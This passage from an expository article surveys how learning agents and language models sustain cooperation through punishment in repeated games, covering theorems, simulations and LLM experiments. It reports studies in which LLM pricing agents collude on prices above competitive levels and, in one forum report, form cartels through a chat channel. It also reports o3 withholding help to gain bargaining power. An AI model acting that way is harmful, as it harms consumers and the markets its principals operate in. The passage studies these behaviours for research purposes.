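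These threats keep agents following the learning rule, which may have nothing to do with cooperation. Suppose B always played Left, hoping that A would learn to play Up so that they would get 6 and 2 instead of 3 and 1. Under the repaired rule, this would count as cheating, and A would punish B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, fictitious play leads to mutual defection, so under the repaired version a player would be punished for cooperating. Designers who want cooperation could instead have agents explore the game, follow an agreed plan, such as one from Littman and Stone's algorithm, and punish anyone who deviates from it.

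Bajaj and colleagues say that their approach extends to more than two agents as long as only one of them can deviate. But with three players and 100 actions each, the agents would need a million rounds to see every entry in the payoff table, and they would then have to compute threat values, which is NP-hard. Borgs and colleagues' argument against efficient general-purpose learning rules also applies to these games.

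### When the other player's payoffs are hidden

Seeing the other player's payoffs is a strong assumption. Firms can usually observe a competitor's prices but not its profits.

Without that information, A may not know how to punish B. In the game above, A's harshest punishment is to play Down. If B's payoffs in the two rows were swapped, Down would be a reward and A would have to play Up. B prefers Right in both cases, so A cannot work out which game it is in from anything it observes. A could ask B about its payoffs before they start, but B would gain by claiming that the milder punishment is the harsher one.

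Bajaj and colleagues prove that in some classes of games, no learning algorithm that leads honest players to the one-shot equilibrium can keep the gain from cheating below any fixed multiple. They use two games in which agent 1's payoffs are identical but agent 2's differ. In the first game, agent 2 does best to play its second column. In the second, honest play leads agent 2 to its first column and earns it 10. If agent 2 plays the second column there instead, agent 1 sees exactly what it would see in the first game and responds the same way. This can raise agent 2's payoff to 100 or 1,000, depending on how the game is set up. The proof doesn't apply to games where a player's own payoff reveals the other's, such as zero-sum games.

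Economists have found that not knowing the game at first does little to limit what players can enforce, as long as they all learn the same things about it. Thomas Wiseman proved in 2005 that patient players who observe each other's actions and all receive the same information about the payoffs can experiment first and then sustain nearly any outcome the folk theorem allows in the game they discover. In 2010, Drew Fudenberg and Yuichi Yamamoto gave conditions under which this also works for players who see only noisy public signals and don't know at first how the signals depend on everyone's actions. Like other folk theorems, these results don't include a method for finding the strategies.

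### An unknown partner

An agent may know every payoff but not its partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice picks option 1 or 2, and Bob picks option 1, option 2 or a safe option. Alice's payoff is 2 if they pick the same number, 0 if they pick different numbers, and 1 if Bob picks the safe option.

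Bob either plays 1 until Alice first plays 2, or plays 2 until Alice first plays 1. In both cases, he then plays safe forever. If Alice knew which strategy he was using, she could get 2 in every round. Since she doesn't, the best she can do is toss a coin, which gives her an average of 1.5. Her first move is her only chance to learn his strategy, and if it is wrong, Bob plays safe from then on.

Loftin and Oliehoek also prove that Alice can't be sure of doing as well as the best single option even when Bob always forgives. Forgiving here means that if Alice sticks to one option from any point on, her long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what she did before. Their proof uses a game with N options in which she gets 1 for matching Bob and 0 otherwise, and a Bob designed around her learning algorithm.

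If Alice's algorithm eventually settles on one option, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he matches her if she plays the option she was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps playing at random. With ten options, she averages at most about 0.2, although she would have got 1 by settling on that option.

If Alice's algorithm never stops exploring, Bob predicts how long she will stay with her current option. He plays at random for that long and starts matching her only if she stays longer, which she almost never does. She averages about 0.1, although any of the ten options would have given her 1 if she had stuck with it. To cover algorithms that leave it to chance whether they ever settle, Loftin and Oliehoek combine Bob's two strategies and show that, with ten options, any algorithm can fall short of the best option by about 0.32 or more.

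Earlier algorithms avoided the problem by assuming that a fixed number of rounds is enough to find out how a partner responds to an option. Bob can violate this assumption without meaning any harm. If he uses fictitious play and Alice has chosen option 1 for 1,000 rounds, she has to choose option 2 for about 1,000 more before he switches. Each new experiment therefore takes more rounds as their history of play grows.

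The Bob in the proof is much stranger, because he knows Alice's algorithm and ignores his own payoffs. If her algorithm isn't guaranteed to settle, he may also have to follow a strategy that no program can compute, and nobody knows whether some learning program could cope with every forgiving partner that is itself a program. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that Bob uses the simplest strategy that does best given what he expects of Alice. If he were sure that she would always play 1, this would rule out his threats, because always playing 1 himself would be simpler and earn as much. Rubinstein's players deleted their unused punishments for the same reason. But if Bob is unsure what Alice will do, a strategy that reacts to her may be worth the extra complexity.

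Not knowing its own payoffs is the least harmful of the three kinds of missing information, since an agent can learn them by playing. Not knowing the partner's algorithm is worse in theory, but developers can largely avoid the problem by publishing their agents' algorithms or adopting a common one. Not knowing the partner's payoffs probably harms enforcement the most. Even two agents running the same published algorithm can't target punishments if neither knows what the other stands to lose, and each has a reason to mislead the other about it.

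### What Q-learning and gradient learning reach

Most learning agents used in practice were not designed to be in equilibrium with each other. In Q-learning, one of the most common methods, an agent keeps a table that estimates the value of each action in each situation. After every round, it moves the relevant estimate towards the payoff it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. In a repeated game, the situation can be what happened in the last few rounds, so the table can include a punishment, such as a high estimate for defecting after the other player has defected.

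Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove a folk theorem for such learners. The agents are patient and see each other's actions, but needn't know the payoffs. If feasible payoffs give each player more than the lowest level to which the others could hold it with fixed actions, some equilibrium with limited memory comes as close to those payoffs as one likes. In that equilibrium, every deviation strictly lowers the deviator's payoff. If the agents' tables start close enough to the equilibrium, their preferred actions match it in every round with high probability.

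The agents start with the agreed plan and the punishment already in their tables. The theorem shows that their own experiments are unlikely to make them abandon these, but not how they would learn them in the first place. It also applies to permanent mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is an equilibrium of the same strict kind. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that collusion is an inherent feature of learning agents, but their theorems give no reason to expect collusion more than competition. They leave open how close to an equilibrium learners must start in order to reach it, and which equilibria learners reach from the widest range of starting points.

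They prove a similar result for gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities in their strategy in whatever direction seems to raise their payoff. It is less clear that the punishment survives this kind of learning. When everyone complies, how an agent would respond to cheating has no effect on its payoff, so the learning process gets no signal to correct that response. The theorem guarantees only that the agents end up following the equilibrium in situations that actually arise. Two agents could therefore reach full cooperation but no longer have a working threat to enforce it.

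Learners that initially favor defection may never learn to cooperate. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, simulated Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds, so each kept one value estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. They played a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2.5 for defecting on a cooperator and −0.5 for cooperating with a defector. They started with slightly higher estimates for defecting and played 10,000 rounds.

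When one of these agents tries cooperating, the other is usually defecting, so the first agent's estimate of the value of cooperating stays low. To escape mutual defection, both have to try cooperating in the same round, several times in fairly quick succession. If each experiments in a tenth of rounds by picking an action at random, they both try cooperating about once in 400 rounds. Agents that adjusted their estimates slowly never escaped at any of the eight rates of experimentation that Compte tried. Faster adjustment and more experiments made escape almost certain but also made cooperation break down sooner. The best combination gave an average payoff of 1.18, meaning the agents cooperated with each other about 18% of the time.

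These agents can't remember their partner's last move, so they can't follow a punishment strategy, but they sometimes behave as if they had one. When one agent starts defecting on a cooperating partner, the partner's estimate of the value of cooperating falls until it defects too. Mutual defection then lowers both agents' estimates of the value of defecting, and cooperation may look better again. To an observer, this would resemble retaliation followed by forgiveness.

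Compte also let owners build in a small bias towards cooperation. With one combination of settings, two unbiased agents earned an average of 1.16. When one owner added a bias of about 2%, its agent's average rose to 1.38 and the other's to 1.41. With a 4% bias, the averages were 1.45 and 1.56. The biased agent earns less than its partner but more than it did without the bias, so its owner has a selfish reason to keep it.

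### Regret that counts the other player's reaction

Many learning rules are designed to minimise regret, which is usually the difference between what a player earned and what it would have earned by repeating one fixed action, assuming the other players' moves stayed the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players using tit for tat each earn 3 a round. Each has a regret of 2 a round by this measure, because always defecting would have earned 5 if the other's moves had stayed the same. Rules that reduce this kind of regret to zero therefore end in mutual defection.

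Liu and colleagues propose a measure of regret that accounts for the other player's reaction. Under this measure, a player facing tit for tat can gain only by defecting in the last round. That gain is 2 points however long the game lasts, so mutual tit for tat leaves almost no regret.

No learning rule can minimise the new measure against an opponent whose reactions never fade. In one example, the opponent has two possible opening moves. After the first, it copies the player's opening move in round 2, and after the second, it does the opposite. It then repeats its round 2 move forever. The player has to open without knowing which case it is in, so for any learning rule, one of the opponent's two openings leads to permanent defection by the opponent with a probability of at least one half. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting on a cooperator earns 4 points, the player then averages at least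 half a point a round less than it could have. The opponent only has to remember one round, because its own last move preserves its reaction to the player's opening.

Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of past play on players' actions fades over time. One of their guarantees, for a simplified version of the measure, requires this influence to be very weak, so that with two players, past play can't change the probability of any action by more than a factor of 8/7. A player that has just been cheated can then lower its probability of cooperating by at most 1/15, or about seven percentage points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cheater loses roughly 0.3 points from this reaction and the even weaker ones in later rounds, but gains at least 1 point by cheating. So that guarantee covers only players who react too mildly to sustain cooperation. Another of their algorithms allows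 much stronger reactions but requires the opponents to change their strategies slowly.

### Which outcome learning selects

Since both competitive and collusive outcomes can be stable, it matters which one learners end up in. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies agents that know their own payoffs but have to guess the others' strategies. Each agent plays close to a best reply to its guess for many rounds, then tests the guess against what it saw. If the guess fails, the agent draws a new one at random. If it passes, the agent usually keeps it but sometimes draws a new one anyway, less often the more it is earning.

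As such exploration becomes rare, the agents spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria where the worst-off player gets as much as possible. That player is the most likely to explore and disrupt the equilibrium, so equilibria that treat the worst-off player well last longest. Suppose an agent with an average payoff of v per round explores with probability 0.1ᵛ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player then explores with probability 0.1 under mutual defection and 0.001 under mutual cooperation.

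Wang and Wu apply this to the Cournot model, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe each other's output with little noise, then with suitable learning parameters the least profitable firm in every long-run outcome earns more than the least profitable firm in the one-shot equilibrium. If the firms are identical, each firm's profit can come arbitrarily close to an equal share of the monopoly profit.

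Suppose two firms have no costs, can vary their output in steps of half a unit, and face a price of 12 minus total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If each produces 3, they earn 18, but either could then earn 20.25 by producing 4.5. Two rounds of one-shot equilibrium play would reduce the cheater's profit by 4 before discounting, more than the 2.25 it gains, so firms that remember two rounds can sustain the higher profits if γ is above about 0.67. The proof uses a punishment like this only to show that a collusive equilibrium exists, and the learners may settle on a different one. But their strategies specify what to do after every recent history, and must include some response to cheating, or the outcome would not be close to an equilibrium.

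Wang and Wu call collusion inevitable under these conditions, but it could take far too long to matter. Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who remember two rounds have 21 possible histories to consider, counting those at the start of the game. If a guess gives the other player's probability of cooperating after each history in steps of 0.1, there are about 7 × 10²¹ possible guesses, and both players have to draw suitable ones. The method also needs the agents to start and end their test periods together and to restart the game repeatedly, which competing firms would be unlikely to do unless they were already cooperating.

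An owner may also gain by changing how readily its agent explores. In the game between A and B, if both agents explore by the same rule and have enough patience and memory, they learn a plan that gives each about 3.33. If B's owner makes B count its payoffs at three-quarters of their true value when deciding whether to explore, they instead learn a plan that gives A about 2.73 and B about 3.64. A's owner can respond in the same way. The strategies the agents learn are close to equilibrium, but the learning rule itself is not, so it would fail Brafman and Tennenholtz's test.

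## What experiments with AI agents show about punishment

Researchers have let language models and trained agents play repeated games and recorded what happens when a player cheats. Most of these experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma or a similar game, where the harshest punishment is simply to defect. The results therefore show a good deal about whether agents punish, but very little about whether they can find a punishment that is hard to compute.

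### Noticing a deviation

GPT-4 is now an old model, but its response to cheating was unusually clear. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had it play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against other models and simple programs. In each round, both players scored 8 if they cooperated and 5 if they defected, while a lone defector scored 10 and its partner 0. When one program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the rest. GPT-4 never defected against a program that always cooperated, although doing so every round would have raised its score from 80 to 100. It therefore seems to have been reacting to the single defection rather than exploiting a harmless opponent.

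Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, directly asked models what they would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, called the actions L and R, and asked each question 50 times. The answers give a complete strategy, including responses to cheating that might never come up in play. After mutual cooperation, all five models kept cooperating. After the other player cheated, Llama 3.3 70B defected 37 times out of 50, and the other four almost always did.

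Some models do not cooperate to begin with, so they cannot punish defection by withdrawing cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, mostly in ten-round games. The table shows how often some of these models cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, depending on whether the other player had just cooperated or defected.

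| Model | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' study, but hardly ever cooperated with cooperators in Affonso's games. The two studies used different prompts, games and opponents, so none of these percentages should be treated as a fixed trait of a model.

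### How long the punishment lasts

Punishments in the Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in how long they last. We can use the answers that Pal and colleagues collected to calculate what an opponent who always defects would earn in the long run.

| Model | Cooperates after the other player cheats | Cooperates after mutual defection | Average for an opponent that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | never | never | 1 |
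| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | 42% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 56% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never | always | 3 |
| GPT-5 | almost never | almost always | about 3 |

Only GPT-4o imposes the harshest punishment available. Claude Sonnet 4 uses a strategy called Forgiver, which defects for one round after the other player cheats and then cooperates again, even if the other player is still defecting. A permanent defector therefore gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. With a discount factor of γ, this averages

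(5 + γ)/(1 + γ),

which is more than the 3 from cooperating for every γ below 1. The margin is tiny for patient players (3.01 when γ is 0.99), but when γ is 0.5 the defector averages 3.67. A second round of punishment would fix this for any γ above about 0.62.

Pal and colleagues also told the models how likely the game was to end after each round, from 1% to 50%. Claude used Forgiver every time. Llama switched to permanent punishment and used it every time. Permanent punishment deters cheating even at 50%, where γ is 1/2 and no milder threat would work. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the end became more likely, as they should in theory, but none of their strategies was an equilibrium, so by this standard they did worse than Llama, which ignored the probability.

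### Going back to cooperation

GPT-4 didn't forgive a defection by default, but it started cooperating again when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. When they told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which was the most profitable reply because the other player wasn't going to retaliate. Changing the labels, the currency or the cover story made little difference.

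Some other models of that period were milder. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated against opponents who defected less than 30% of the time. An opponent could easily exploit this leniency, but it would be useful where players sometimes defect by accident.

For newer models, Affonso distinguishes "strict reciprocators", including most of the Claude models, from "grudge-holders", such as the Gemini 3 models, which punish any defection permanently. The evidence for this distinction is weaker than it looks, because tit for tat and permanent punishment both call for defection right after the other player defects. A cooperation rate of 0.3% instead of 4.5% at that point therefore doesn't show which strategy a model is using. To find out, we would need to see what the model does once the other player has gone back to cooperating.

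The Gemini models do cooperate less often after their partner cooperates, which would fit a grudge, but a simpler explanation for part of the gap is that Gemini 3 Pro always defects in the tenth and last round. Even with a partner that never defected, a model that played tit for tat for nine rounds and then defected would cooperate after only eight of its partner's nine earlier moves, or 89%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 77.5%, so last-round defection could account for about half of the shortfall from 100%.

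### Is it the threat that keeps them cooperating?

Agents might cooperate because they expect punishment or because their training has made them cooperative. A known last round helps to separate the two, since nobody can punish a defection there. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds, more than 54% of the time through round nine, and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds. So the threat of retaliation seems to matter a great deal to Gemini and is at most part of the story for Claude. (Affonso tested these larger models only against fixed strategies, with one game per condition, so the exact figures are shaky.)

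Pal and colleagues also ran games of exactly ten rounds. Only one of the five models, GPT-5, defected at the end, and none reasoned backwards from the last round to defect earlier.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared one-shot and repeated games using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximise its own points. In one-shot games, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. When there was an 80% chance of another round and the models could see the previous three rounds, they achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation, averaged over four games. Since the payoffs and the goal were the same, the difference must come from repetition.

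This result is hard to reconcile with one from Pal and colleagues. When they added "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost every time. Their prompt also required a one-letter answer, which left no room for visible reasoning, but Gemini 3 Flash cooperated well without reasoning in the other study. Perhaps newer models are better at working out that cooperating can earn them more points, or perhaps the longer prompt about future rounds made this clearer.

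In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. The models quickly arrived on their own at prices and profits above the competitive level. The researchers then studied how the models behaved in situations that don't arise while everyone keeps prices high, and found that concern about price wars was one reason for the high prices. The threat of a price war can work without anyone carrying it out, so the prices alone would not have revealed it.

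Language models may have an advantage over the gradient learners discussed earlier, which get no signal to maintain a punishment they never use. A language model can learn about price wars from its training data before it sets its first price. But the prospect of retaliation was only one reason prices rose, and Fish and colleagues also found that innocuous-looking phrases in the instructions could change how far they rose.

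Sellers that can talk don't need to infer a plan from each other's prices. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum report, describes models from every major developer, told only to maximise profit, using an optional chat channel to form cartels and set price floors. Talking lets sellers agree on a target, but they still need some response to undercutting to maintain a price floor.

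### Three players, and games that should be easy

Tewolde and colleagues' four games can be compared with the folk theorem. The middle column below gives the lowest discount factor (γ) at which permanent punishment sustains full cooperation, calculated from each game's payoffs. An 80% chance of another round corresponds to a γ of 0.8, which is high enough in all four games.

| Game | Lowest γ for full cooperation | Share of the possible gain achieved |
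|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0.625 | 89% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.5 | 77% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.25 | 36% |
| Three-player public goods game | 0.5 | 33% |

The models did best in the game that requires the most patience. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and whoever names the lower number gains at the other's expense. Cooperation in this game requires very little patience, but the models achieved only about a third of the gain from cooperating.

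GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen frequently defected in the first round of the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, so the players never established a plan that punishment could enforce. In the public goods game, a player can punish a cheater only by stopping its own contributions, which hurts the third player just as much and may lead it to retaliate.

These averages include matches with weak partners. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually moved to whichever models earned the most, repetition achieved 99% of the possible gain. This is encouraging, but it assumes users can tell which models do well and are free to switch.

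The researchers also tested three alternatives to playing repeatedly with the same partner. With reputation, players met new partners each round and could see those partners' records. With mediation, players could delegate their move to a mediator that acted according to who else had delegated. With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on each other's actions. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

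| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 23% |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 32% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

All of these except the one-shot game can support full cooperation in theory, at least with long enough records. Reputation depends on strangers to punish defectors, and the models were bad at this. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Contracts and mediators don't depend on later punishment, but somebody has to enforce the payments or run the mediator, and the folk theorem was meant to show that cooperation is possible without such a party.

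### When punishing has a price

In the games so far, the punishers protect themselves by defecting. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of two to twelve agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents can fine each other, but an agent that imposes a fine also loses some reward.

Each agent first learns to recognise defection by predicting which of another agent's actions would harm it most. It then scales its fines to the harm. In a version of the public goods game, an agent that contributed nothing got the full fine, one that contributed a little got 79% of it, and one that contributed somewhat more got 70%. The agent also tracks whether its fines reduce defection. If its only evidence is the last four periods, and fines failed in three of them, it punishes only a quarter of further defections.

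In one game, each of five players either keeps one unit or puts it into a pool, which is tripled and split equally among them. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, a net loss of 0.4. If each of the other four fines a non-contributor by δ (here the size of the fine), contributing is the better choice when 4δ exceeds 0.4, or δ is above 0.1. In training, agents needed slightly larger fines than this. They all learned to contribute when δ was at least 0.3, even if the punisher lost as much as 1.4 units per fine, but at 0.2 they did so only if the punisher lost fairly little.

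In the Coin Game described earlier, recognising defection mattered far more than knowing when to give up on punishment. The group's total reward fell from 24.63 to 0.01 when Tang and colleagues replaced the trained detector with an untrained one, but barely changed when they made the agents punish every defection they detected. Among copies of the same agent, defection soon became rare, so there was little futile punishment to avoid.

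A punisher that stops fining persistent cheaters saves money, but an opponent that knew this rule could keep defecting until the fines stopped. Tang and colleagues tested fixed opponents and ordinary learners, which would not plan that far ahead.

A formula also decides whether these agents punish, and training adjusts only the rest of their behaviour, so they are much like the agents discussed earlier that were built to commit. When Tang and colleagues gave other learning algorithms a costly punishing action and let them learn when to use it, most never learned to use it effectively. One algorithm gave agents extra reward for punishing, but both players in the Coin Game ended up punishing everything and never learned to collect coins. The experiments therefore support the idea that fines can sustain cooperation if agents impose them reliably, but give some reason to doubt that self-interested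 learners will do so unprompted.

### More reasoning, more memory

Comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning give the cleanest evidence of reasoning's effect, which is close to zero. In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash achieved 63% of the possible gain with reasoning and 65% without. In Affonso's study, the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 had cooperation rates of 39.3% and 39.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 26.5% with reasoning and 28.5% without.

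Model size is more clearly related to cooperation. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and the larger Claude models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than Haiku. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum benchmark of more than 100 models, also found that larger models in a series defect less. But developers train their models differently, and more capable models don't reliably cooperate more. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 often withheld help to gain bargaining power, even in tasks where it lost nothing by helping.

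Giving models more memory also had mixed effects. When Pal and colleagues showed models the last two rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 punished defection for longer and its strategy was an equilibrium, but Gemini's and Llama's strategies were not. In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, showing models two, three or four past rounds made little difference.

We can learn little about computing budgets from these experiments, because the games require so little computation. A model that has worked out that it should defect after a defection can't find a harsher punishment by thinking longer. It may also be recalling that strategy rather than working it out, since the Prisoner's Dilemma and its famous strategies appear throughout the text that models learn from. Pal and colleagues renamed the actions L and R, but the game is still easy to recognize from its payoffs of 5,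 3, 1 and 0.

### An experiment on hard punishments

The hardness results concern games with three or more players, particularly those in which the punishers must randomise without a shared secret. The three-player public goods game doesn't test this, because the two punishers can inflict the harshest punishment without randomising, by ceasing to contribute. Tang and colleagues' fines don't test it either, because each agent can impose them alone.

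A small first experiment could use the H/T game. Three models would agree on the plan that gives player 3 an average of 0.7, with all messages public and each model able to run code. The experiment would test whether, if player 3 cheated, the other two would exchange keys and hold it to 1/2, or randomise separately and leave it with 3/4. Current models can surely do the cryptography when asked. It is harder to guess whether they would do it unprompted and without leaking the seed.

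The planted-clique games would test hardness itself, because the difference between a good punishment and a poor one is large in these games. Researchers could hide a clique in a new random graph for each trial, so that no model could have seen the game before. They would tell one pair of punishers where the clique is, tell a second pair nothing, and give a third pair only a shared secret seed. All three pairs would get the same tools and time.

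Scoring would be easy because a program can compute the deviator's best reply to any punishment. If the theory is right, the first pair should keep the deviator's payoff close to 0. The third pair, using linear programming, should do at least as well, because the harshest correlated punishment is at least as severe as the harshest uncorrelated one. On large enough graphs, the second pair should be unable to push the payoff much below 0.38, so it could not enforce a plan that gives the deviator 0.2.

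On small graphs, even the second pair could find the clique by brute force, so researchers would have to increase the graph size and the computing budget together and measure how quickly the required budget grows. If it grew only polynomially, the models would have found a method unknown to complexity theorists, which would be evidence against the planted clique conjecture.
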